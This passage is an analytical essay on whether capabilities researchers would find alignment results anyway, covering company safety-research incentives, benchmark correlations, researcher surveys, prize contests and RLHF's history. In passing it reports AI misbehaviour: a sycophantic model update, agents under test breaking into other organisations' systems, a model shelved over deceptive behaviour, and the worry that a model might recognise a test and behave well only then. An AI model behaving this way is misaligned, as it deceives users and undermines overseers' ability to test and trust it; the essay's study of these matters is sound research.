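Reassigning researchers does not make them patient, though. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered academics hypothetical grants whose size and length varied at random. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on researchers without a permanent post. Larger grants and longer grants each made researchers less concerned with speed. Although the grants were hypothetical, the results suggest that work on risky questions requires job security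 as well as funding. An engineer with a launch date has little of that security, even on a very high salary.

### What companies gain from each safety topic

Delaney, Guest and Williams asked which safety topics companies have a reason to study in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into eleven topics. Four topics accounted for 69 of the papers: 31 were on better use of human feedback, 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness and 9 on safety evaluations. The other seven topics had 11 papers in total.

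Companies keep some research private, so the count alone could mislead. Delaney and colleagues therefore also considered how much research on each topic would improve a company's reputation, ease its compliance with regulation, and make its products more useful. Training on human feedback scores well on all three. Even within that topic, they expected companies to prefer methods that work now, such as RLHF, over methods that need years of development, such as debate between AI systems.

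Interpretability fits the commercial explanation less well. It may help engineers design better models, but nobody knows which improvements it would bring, and most customers would not notice. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought that the company's values and history might explain this better than general incentives. All three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so some of the 80 papers would probably exist even if safety research were never profitable. The count therefore probably overestimates what commercial incentives alone would lead companies to publish.

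For some topics, a company may be better off not knowing. Model organisms of misalignment, for example, are models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to study it and test whether safety methods remove it. The count includes one paper on them. Publishing such work could alarm the public and strengthen the case for regulation. It could also hurt the company in court, because a company is more likely to lose a negligence case if there is proof it knew its product might be unsafe. The formula subtracts these harms from the value of the fix, which can make the total negative.

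Other topics have milder versions of this problem. Reducing a model's tendency to seek power may make it a worse agent, since customers want agents that plan and pursue goals persistently. When several companies' systems interact and something goes wrong, fault is hard to assign, so no company expects much of the blame. Companies do want safety evaluations, but they gain most from evaluations that their models pass. Counting every company evaluator as a possible discoverer of an unwelcome result therefore overstates the chance that one will find it, or at least that anyone outside the company will hear of it.

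In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to stay neglected. Safety by design covers theory, including agent foundations, and attempts to build provably safe AI. They found no papers on AI control, but saw nothing in it that conflicted with companies' interests and thought companies would adopt it if outsiders showed that it worked. The first people in the field would then be hard to replace, but later ones would be much easier.

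The forecast for model organisms has held up only partly. Anthropic has since published several projects of this kind, including one in which researchers practise auditing a model that was deliberately made misaligned. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this because Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach. But Anthropic's alignment researchers do this work, so it is not evidence that capabilities researchers would have done the same.

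A later informal count covered the three companies' publications up to 2025 but sorted them only into safety, capabilities and other work, so it can't show whether the companies' interest has moved between safety topics.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Capabilities researchers can also improve safety without trying to, for example if more capable models are automatically more truthful. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happens.

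They first scored 26 chat models on general capability. They took the models' results on twelve ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on the same scale. The capability score was the weighted mix of these results along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model always did better on safety, and a negative correlation means it tended to do worse.

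| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising strong models | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −28% to −43% |
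| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −67% |

For comparison, the twelve capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so several well-known safety benchmarks tracked general capability at least as closely as the capability benchmarks tracked each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly measured capability, and they advised safety researchers to work on problems that making models larger would not solve.

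This suggests that some alignment researchers are replaceable because more capable models would produce the same results. Someone who trained a model to avoid common misconceptions in 2022 was probably just speeding up an improvement that larger models would soon have brought anyway. But making models larger would not have fixed sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and on this evidence would have made it worse.

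This inference is limited because each correlation is for a single benchmark, and benchmarks on the same topic can support opposite conclusions. Calibration, which means being confident only when one is likely to be right, is an example. In language models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it combines calibration with accuracy. A measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20%.

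Supervising models that are more capable than people is a harder case. Ren and colleagues classed its benchmarks as capability tests and suspected that many of the methods were ordinary capability research under another name. But researchers use these benchmarks to test whether a weaker judge can get true answers from a stronger model. A high correlation between benchmark scores and general capability shows that stronger models know more of the answers, but not that people can tell when a model gives them a false one.

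Companies may work on a safety problem even if progress on it has a low or negative correlation with capability. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, yet companies work hard on preventing them because a model that explains how to build a weapon would cause a scandal. Delaney and colleagues thought companies probably did even more robustness work than their papers suggested, since publishing a defence can help attackers. Alignment results are hardest to get from researchers outside the field when greater capability doesn't produce them and customers don't ask for them.

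Ren and colleagues also noticed incentives that distort any count of who works on alignment. Companies want a reputation for responsible development, and academics want grants, so both have reasons to describe capability research as safety research. Some papers pass as safety work only because a famous safety team wrote them. A count of safety papers from outside the alignment field will therefore include some that do little besides make models more capable.

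All of this describes models from 2024 and earlier, the best of which were far weaker than the models sold in 2026. The signs for particular benchmarks may have changed, especially where companies have since trained models to avoid a fault.

### What recent failures attracted

Some events since then have tested the claim that failures attract effort. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model a few days after releasing it, because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that the training had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, and that its checks before release had not tested specifically for sycophancy.

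A commercial signal therefore helped cause the fault, and commercial embarrassment led OpenAI to fix it. OpenAI restored the earlier version and promised to add sycophancy to its checks, neither of which required a new alignment result. Ren and colleagues had already run a published sycophancy benchmark on 26 models the year before and found that the problem grew with capability. The scandal led a company to use a kind of test that safety researchers had already built, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that product teams would have worked out the problem for themselves.

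The incidents of July 2026, in which agents under test broke into real systems, were more serious because the systems belonged to other organisations. Afterwards Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, nearly four times the 40 technical safety staff it had in the 2025 list of alignment organisations. The move shows how quickly a company can reassign people when a failure is expensive. It also suggests that the high switching costs Myers found in medicine do not apply to employees whose managers can reassign them.

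But the 150 engineers moved to work that limits the damage an agent can do, such as securing the systems around it. Little of that work would explain why an agent given a test tried to break into somebody else's computers. Nothing about the move suggests that many of the engineers became potential discoverers of alignment results. They were more likely to produce substitutes for those results, and the substitutes may well be adequate for the agents of 2026 but not for stronger ones.

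OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that alignment can be commercially valuable before an accident happens. OpenAI found the model's deceptive behaviour in its own tests, before any customer had the model, and that was enough to stop the launch.

The decision became public at the end of September 2026, so it is too early to say whether it will lead to research or another patch. The company might train the model to pass the tests, which is the quickest way to release the product. It could instead find out why the behaviour appeared, which would take longer but help other developers more. A race to release makes the first option more tempting, much as competition made biologists skip checks.

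Both companies were also under heavy public scrutiny, and a company that nobody was watching might have released GPT-6.1 Astra.

### From strongly to weakly rewarded results

The table ranks kinds of result by how strong an incentive companies have to produce them. The ranking is a judgement based on the 2024 count, the benchmark correlations and the later incidents, not on paper counts alone. The table omits unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model and is mainly a defence against misuse.

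| Kind of result | Papers in the 2024 count | Reasons for its place |
|---|---|---|
| Getting models to follow instructions and learn from feedback | 31 | Customers notice at once, and scores rise with capability |
| Making models hard to trick | 10 | Failures cause scandals; companies may keep methods private |
| Getting models to report honestly on their work | 3 | Agents are hard to sell without it, but the worst cases are hard to see |
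| Understanding what happens inside models | 19 | Product gains are real but indirect; one company did most of the work |
| Testing for dangerous abilities and aims | 9 | Regulators and the public want tests; companies prefer ones they pass |
| Limiting models that seek power or may be misaligned | 3 | Little reward until agents cause harm, then a strong one for containment |
| Preventing failures between different companies' systems | 0 | Nobody knows who would take the blame |
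| Building deceptive models in order to study them | 1 | Bad publicity and legal risk |
| Proving AI safe, and theory about agents | 2 | No use in present products |

The earlier worked example set capabilities researchers' incentive, relative to that of alignment researchers, at 0.5 for keeping agents within scope and 0.05 for detecting hidden aims. The shelved release supports the first figure. The second is plausible for a company with no reason to suspect a problem, but it looks too low for OpenAI after September 2026, because a company that has caught one model being deceptive will want to know whether the next one is too.

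An item can also move up the table when somebody else makes a discovery. A reliable test for hidden aims makes the failure visible, which gives product teams a reason to look for the fix. Suppose the total rate of discovery for the fix is 0.033 a year while nobody can see the failure and 0.28 a year once they can, the rates from the worked example for weights of 0.1% and 10%. If developers need the fix in five years, the chance that somebody finds it in time is 75% if the test exists from the start and 15% without the test.

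Inventing the test contributes more than the weighted count for that one result would suggest, because the test also leads capabilities researchers to work on the next result. This only happens if the company runs the test and acts on a bad outcome. If doing so would mean losing a launch, the commercial pressure that rewards the fix also gives the company a reason not to run the test.

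## Whether capabilities researchers know the questions and have the skills

A company can pay its engineers to work on an alignment problem, but they have to know that the problem exists and be able to solve it. The weighted count includes these two factors as attention and skill. Surveys of AI researchers give a rough idea of attention. The best evidence on skill comes from economists' studies of outsiders who took up a field's problems in other sciences.

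### Which alignment ideas researchers know

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. They answered on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published at NeurIPS, and about 100 were doctoral students. Roughly one in ten replied.

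The safety terms ranged from the familiar alignment problem to much more obscure ideas. Scalable oversight means supervising systems more capable than the people supervising them. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different goals to adopt the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is an old proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and had longer to think.

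| Term | Knew at least a little about it (all experts) | Same, academics only |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 67% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | 42% | 37% |
| Instrumental convergence | 37% | 30% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 23% | 20% |
| Logistic regression | 98% | 100% |
| Markov random fields | 59% | 56% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 57% | 74% |

Fewer people knew the safety terms well or fairly well: 47% for the alignment problem, 23% for scalable oversight and 21% for instrumental convergence. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 37% knew at least a little about it.

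These figures include a few safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through a safety fellowship. They made up 9% of the people who gave an occupation, probably eight people. If all eight knew instrumental convergence well, about 13% of everyone else did. People interested in safety were probably more likely to reply. If knowing the term made someone twice as likely to answer, the true share outside the safety group would be about 7%.

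A vocabulary test understates what people know, though. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Most machine-learning researchers do roughly this whenever they train a model, yet 43% of the experts knew little more than the name. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Fewer knew much about instrumental convergence, which predicts this, so some must have picked up the idea without the term.

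People who knew the ideas were also more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The other links were weaker. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worried people may read more about safety. Whatever the cause, attention and incentive tend to occur in the same people, so multiplying average attention by average incentive gives capabilities researchers a weight that is somewhat too low.

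Field also gave each participant one of four short passages to read. One was by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher and textbook author, and another was a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but only 87 people reached this part of the study, too few to show that the reading caused the change. Reading a page of argument is probably not enough to make a capabilities researcher a potential discoverer of alignment results.

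### Important, but no more urgent than other work

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues explained the alignment problem to researchers before asking their views on it. In October 2023 they contacted people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on risk, and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate. Where they checked for response bias, they found none large enough to change the results much.

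The alignment questions began with a summary of Russell's argument that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents who saw it, 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. Most (57%) thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

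Someone who finds a problem important and hard, but no more pressing than their own, has little reason to switch to it. Incentive matters here as much as attention, because the respondents had just read an explanation of the problem and still didn't rank it above their own work.

People disagree about how to read the word "important". In *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a forum discussion of the results, one person thought it crazy not to put the problem among the most important in the field. Another view was that a problem is important only when someone has a reasonable way to attack it, however large its consequences. If many respondents used the word in that sense, their answers could change quickly once somebody found a promising method.

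Grace and colleagues also found that 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did. Their definition of safety research included policy research and making models easier to interpret, so the result doesn't show support for alignment research in particular. Respondents could also give this answer without committing to do any of the research themselves.

The respondents expected visible misbehaviour more than hidden misbehaviour. When asked about AI systems in 2043, 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of the survey's eleven traits that the median respondent put below an even chance. And 55% thought that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Researchers who think that are unlikely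 to spend much time reading about how a model might conceal its aims.

Worry has grown since then. AI Impacts released the fourth round of this survey series in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group emailed 19,874 researchers in December 2024. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% the year before.

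The wording of the question about extinction seems to have only a limited effect on the answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four versions used in 2023 gave a median of 5%, and the other gave 10%. But these estimates are a poor measure of attention to alignment, because a researcher can answer 10% without being able to name an open question whose answer would lower that probability.

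The fourth survey is also out of date, because its fieldwork came before the incidents of 2026. The newest poll is much smaller. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written papers on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But most respondents thought the main dangers were how people would use AI and how its spread would affect society. Someone with those concerns may work on detecting fake videos and never ask whether the model itself is trustworthy.

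### University researchers and lab researchers

All these surveys recruit people who publish. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the companies that train the leading models, because those companies have published less and less at the venues from which it draws names. This gap is serious because researchers at those companies would have the largest weight for many alignment results.

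There is slight evidence that capabilities researchers at frontier labs pay more attention than academics do to where AI is heading. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier labs in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and the academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample is too small to support a percentage, but working with the newest models could plausibly make someone think harder about what the next ones will do.

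The academics are cautious because earlier generations of AI researchers promised too much and lost their reputations in the "AI winters", the periods of disappointment that followed. Their successors learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic AI researcher, describes how a young woman sat down and immediately asked when the intelligence explosion would happen. That was less than a decade ago, and the question seemed absurdly forward.

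That habit most reduces attention to questions about systems that do not exist yet. The same author observes that so many capabilities already exist that thinking about risk no longer takes much speculation. If so, the attention factor for a question should rise when the systems it concerns arrive, and a 2024 survey will understate that factor for a result someone might find in 2027.

### Scientists who stopped reading each other

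Scientists who stop reading each other's work can drift towards different questions and also produce less. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied this in the First World War by comparing scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own side. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations. The loss was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%. So most of the value of reading another community's work may come from a handful of its best papers, and a capabilities researcher who reads only those papers in alignment might miss little.

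Soviet and American mathematicians spent much longer apart, because the Soviet government restricted travel and contact with the West for decades. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that Soviet mathematicians wrote a great deal about differential equations, while Americans did more statistics and operations research. Both communities were large and excellent, but each left whole areas mostly to the other.

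After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. Americans whose specialities overlapped with the newcomers' then published less, became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions and wrote fewer outstanding papers. The newcomers' work made up for the lost papers, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole grew much. In a later paper, they showed that American mathematicians had moved away from the fields that received the most émigrés.

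That is a problem for estimates that add the two groups' rates of discovery together. If a thousand capabilities researchers took up a question, some of the alignment researchers already working on it might leave or fail to get their next grant, and the total rate would rise by less than the headcount suggests. The effect should be weaker in alignment than it was in mathematics, where the number of university posts hardly grew. AI companies pay their own staff, so a new team there does not take jobs from an outside alignment group. It may still take that group's conference slots or lead its funder to think the topic is covered.

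Neither separation closely resembles the one between alignment and capabilities research. A German chemist in 1916 struggled to get hold of a British journal, whereas a capabilities researcher can download almost any alignment paper in a minute but usually doesn't, for lack of interest. This barrier is much easier to cross, and when an alignment paper becomes famous, people across machine learning will read it within days. But it may also last longer, because the wartime scientists wanted to read each other's work and could do so once contact reopened, while machine-learning researchers already have access and would need a reason to use it.

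Capabilities and alignment researchers also have partly different goals, whereas Soviet and American mathematicians were all trying to prove theorems. Even if every capabilities researcher read every alignment paper, many would keep working on making training cheaper, because that is their job.

Distance does help replaceability in one way. Researchers who share papers and supervisors tend to get stuck in the same places, as Diaconis and his American colleagues did, while a group that developed separately may have a different approach.

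### Outsiders who were waiting to come in

Skilled people sometimes stay out of a field although nothing formally prevents them from joining. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studies 452 eminent life scientists who died before the end of their careers. It compares what happened in their small subfields after their deaths with what happened in similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

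After the star's death, collaborators published less in the subfield, and people who had never collaborated with the star published 8.6% more. These non-collaborators' papers drew on different earlier work, and a disproportionate number of them became highly cited.

These outsiders could have done good work in the subfield all along, so they had probably stayed away for other reasons, such as reluctance to challenge its leader. Fewer came where the field was tightly knit. Alignment research has some of the same features, including its own forums and vocabulary and a small number of funders, so a talented newcomer may find it hard to get others to consider their work.

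But these outsiders were life scientists moving to a neighbouring subject, and 8.6% is a modest increase. They also took the subfields in new directions, so the particular result that the star would have found next may have taken a long time to appear, even while the field as a whole did well. Under the strict definition of replaceability, that others would find the same result, the star may have been harder to replace than the increase in papers suggests.

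### Problems that come with a prize

Contests provide better evidence on skill, because anyone can try a problem and somebody judges the answers. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had failed to solve in their own laboratories and had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers cash prizes for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists took an interest, and they solved about 30% of the problems.

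Among scientists who submitted a solution, those whose own field was further from the problem were more likely to win. Self-selection probably explains part of this. A chemist submits answers to many chemistry problems, including long shots, but attempts a biology problem only after spotting an answer, so the finding doesn't show that a random outsider would do better than a random insider. It does mean that a few people in distant fields already have what it takes to solve a problem, and that nobody could have identified them beforehand.

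The 70% of problems that nobody solved matter just as much, because each problem had a clear statement and a cash prize, and there were more than 70 interested scientists per problem.

Computer programmers did even better in a contest that Lakhani and colleagues described in *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (2013). The task, from immunology, was to work out which gene segments had combined to make each of many immune-system genes. The organisers rewrote it as a general computing problem, so contestants needed no biology, and offered $6,000 in prizes over two weeks. They received more than 600 submissions, with 89 different approaches. Thirty submissions beat MegaBLAST, the standard program from the US National Institutes of Health. The best was more accurate and about 1,000 times faster.

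This is strong evidence that people with ordinary programming skill can overtake specialists very quickly. But an expert had already done much of the work by recognising that the problem mattered, stripping out the biology and devising a score that a computer could calculate. The organisers supplied the attention and the incentive, so the contest measured only the skill factor in the weighted count. The same is true of InnoCentive. Neither study shows how many of those programmers or scientists would have come across the problem by themselves, but probably almost none would have.

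Some alignment problems would make good contests. A company could publish web pages that contain hidden instructions, and reward whoever trains an agent to ignore them most reliably while still doing its job. Other problems are harder to turn into contests. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley, offered prizes for ways to make a model report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but the problem remains open. No computer could score the entries, so the judges had to read each one and try to imagine a case in which it would fail. They could usually find one.

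That contest also provided attention and money, but mostly to people who already followed alignment research, so it is weaker evidence about outsiders than the others are. It still suggests that turning a vague alignment question into one with a score does more to bring in outsiders than a prize alone would.

### Which questions need rarer training

Much experimental alignment work needs only ordinary machine-learning skill. Training a model to follow instructions, making it resist tricks, and giving a small model a bad habit in order to study it all involve collecting data, running a standard training method and measuring the result. Tens of thousands of people can do this, and an engineer who does it every day may be better at it than the average alignment researcher. Field's safety researchers knew machine-learning concepts slightly less well than the other participants, although only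 about eight safety researchers took part. For these questions, a skill factor near one is reasonable, and attention is also near one inside a product team.

It is harder to say whether capabilities researchers have the skills to design the test for hidden aims. The engineering is ordinary, but the designer has to imagine how a capable model might recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. Few people have practised this. Security engineers may come closest, because their work involves imagining what an opponent might do, but most of them are left out of a count of machine-learning researchers.

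The earlier example assigned capabilities researchers 0.05 for incentive, 0.05 for attention and 0.4 for skill on this question, which gave a 28% chance of discovery within ten years. Field's survey suggests that 0.05 for attention is low but defensible. Perhaps 7 to 15% of researchers outside safety know the relevant ideas well, though fewer will have the question in mind on a working day.

Raising attention to 0.15 increases the ten-year chance only to 31%. Raising skill to the level of alignment researchers, while leaving attention at 0.05, gives 30%. If capabilities researchers had the question in mind as often as alignment researchers do, the chance would be 55%, even with the original skill and the same weak incentive. The contests mostly provide evidence that outsiders are clever, which should change the estimate very little because skill is the smallest of the three obstacles.

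Theory requires rarer training, but this doesn't necessarily favour alignment researchers, because most of them lack it too. Suppose that 5% of 600 alignment researchers and 1% of 50,000 capabilities researchers know enough logic and probability theory to prove a result like logical induction. That is 30 alignment researchers and 500 capabilities researchers, but a capabilities researcher is only a fifth as likely to have the skills, so the skill factor is 0.2. If the attention factor is 0.02 because the question is obscure, and the incentive factor is 0.05 because no product depends on the answer, each capabilities researcher counts as 0.02% of an alignment researcher. All 50,000 together then count as ten alignment researchers. The mathematicians who might replace a theorist mostly work outside machine learning, so even the full count omits them.

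Some results depend on experience training the largest models, which requires a job at one of a few companies. By the earlier rough figures, about 915 capabilities researchers and 85 alignment researchers have such jobs. The first group is about eleven times as large as the second, but the skill factor averaged over all 50,000 capabilities researchers is only about 0.13, because nearly all of them lack such jobs. For these results it is better to compare just these two groups.

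Researchers with access to the strongest models may also be becoming cut off from everyone else. In the 2025 interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, university researchers will be studying weaker models than the ones that matter most, and will have to guess what the stronger ones do.

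## Who found past alignment results first, and who else found them

Surveys and contests give only indirect estimates of who might find an alignment result. Past results are a more direct check because their dates, citations and finders' stated motives are on record. RLHF is one of the best-documented results, but people still argue about what would have happened without the alignment researchers who developed it.

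### Learning from preferences before 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Usually a programmer writes the reward or a game's score supplies it. Here, a second network learned the reward from people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. If that network gives two clips total rewards of R1 and R2, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

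exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

A clip that scores one point more than another should win against it 73% of the time. With about an hour of a person's time, the robots learned behaviours that are hard to specify with a handwritten reward, such as a backflip.

Most of these components were old. The formula dates from 1952 and resembles the rating system for chess players. Christiano and colleagues cited ten earlier papers, from 2011 to 2016, on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. They said their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as work by Riad Akrour and others in 2012 and 2014. Akrour's tasks were much simpler, with at most four degrees of freedom, and his rewards were weighted sums of hand-coded features.

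Christiano and colleagues presented scale as their main contribution. They applied their method to robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to games without hand-coded features. Their short clips let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour had, with less than ten times the human effort.

The basic method existed before alignment researchers worked on it, so it clearly didn't depend on them. Somebody else would probably have scaled it up soon, too. In September 2017, three months later, a team from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas published a deep-learning version of TAMER, an older method in which a person rates an agent's behaviour as it acts. Their agent learned to play Atari bowling from fifteen minutes of feedback. The method was closely related to RLHF, but it predicted ratings instead of choices between clips.

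Christiano and colleagues said they wanted to use reinforcement learning on tasks whose goals are hard to specify, which is an ordinary capabilities aim. They also hoped to address concerns that AI systems would pursue objectives that differ from people's values.

### The alignment team's plan

The RLHF researcher who later defended the method had been writing since 2015 about training AI on people's evaluations of its actions. He saw RLHF as a first step towards methods for cases where people cannot easily judge the consequences of an action.

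By his account, he considered simulating the human feedback, but his manager persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. His team also tried the method on language models in mid-2017, using the recurrent networks of the time, but the results did not look good enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018. A colleague who had joined to work on debate between AI systems built a larger team that year, which finished the language version in September 2019.

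In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used 5,000 human comparisons to teach GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, to continue a story in a positive or vividly descriptive style. Summarising took 60,000 comparisons and worked less well. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the original text, and the people comparing summaries liked this, perhaps because copying is an easy way to be accurate.

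A model trained only to please the reward network can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained on

r − β × log(π/ρ),

where r is the predicted reward, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, ρ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model loses reward for text that it has made much likelier than it was at the start.

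In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) said they wanted to make reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote that longer-term worries about misaligned AI were part of their motivation. They improved the data by training and monitoring the people who compared summaries. Readers preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries.

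### Darmstadt and MIT

Other groups were already training language systems on human preferences, for reasons unrelated to alignment. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL* (also the name of Akrour's 2012 method), wanted to summarise documents without having people write reference summaries, because a simple evaluation using them had once taken 3,000 hours of work. A user chose the better of two summaries, and the system learned a ranking of summaries from these choices and used it as the reward for reinforcement learning. Their 2019 paper, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, used neural networks for the reinforcement learning.

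All three worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt. In September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's first results on language models, the Darmstadt group and colleagues at Bar-Ilan University published very similar results. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries. The model worked better when it learned which of two summaries people preferred, using the same 1952 formula, than when it learned the ratings themselves. They then trained two summarising systems on the learned reward. In one test, five readers rated summaries of 30 news articles, and one of the new systems received the highest rating for 70% of the articles, compared with 33% and 7% for two earlier systems.

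Ziegler and colleagues called the work by Böhm and colleagues "concurrent work", and Stiennon and colleagues later wrote that they followed both groups. Böhm and colleagues had a purely practical motive. The standard automatic score for summaries, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, hardly distinguished good summaries from mediocre ones.

It is harder to say whether this was an independent discovery. Böhm and colleagues did not cite the 2017 paper, but three of them had written APRIL, which did. APRIL cites the Atari work as one example of preference-based reinforcement learning, beside work on robots by researchers who had also been at Darmstadt. The group therefore knew about OpenAI's project but had its own teachers and its own reasons for the work. Gao and colleagues could probably have written APRIL even if the 2017 paper had never existed.

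The Darmstadt group had much less computing power than OpenAI and ran the APRIL experiments on a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. Böhm and colleagues left the language model inside their reward unchanged, partly because adjusting it would have taken too many resources. They also used their learned reward only to teach systems which sentences to extract, whereas OpenAI trained the language model itself. Böhm's group suggested trying the idea on translation and dialogue, so somebody would probably have applied it to chatbots eventually, but perhaps not on a university budget.

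Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at MIT trained chatbots on signs of enjoyment, such as cheerful replies and longer conversations, in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They argued that asking people to press a button for good answers would not scale. They also penalised the chatbot for straying from the model it started as, and OpenAI credited Jaques's group for the similar penalty in its own formula. The language-model version of RLHF therefore came partly from outside the alignment field, and researchers inside and outside the field influenced each other.

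### From summaries to products

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, but the model often failed to follow instructions because it had learned only to continue text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the fix, InstructGPT, as a project of OpenAI's alignment team. They had 40 contractors write good answers and rank the model's answers to a wide range of prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate the good answers, then trained it further using a reward model built from the rankings. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

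In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for all its customers, Fortune (2022) reported. OpenAI described this as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product, and said the models had already been in beta for more than a year. But the early versions from which Ouyang and colleagues took customers' prompts were trained only by imitation, so a cruder substitute for RLHF reached customers before RLHF did.

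Anthropic published its own assistant trained with RLHF in April 2022, and DeepMind published one called Sparrow that September. ChatGPT followed in November.

### The dispute over who counts

The RLHF researcher defended his work by claiming that the method was bound to arrive. A critic replied that ChatGPT's success came mostly from RLHF, and that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF training between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put that interval at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

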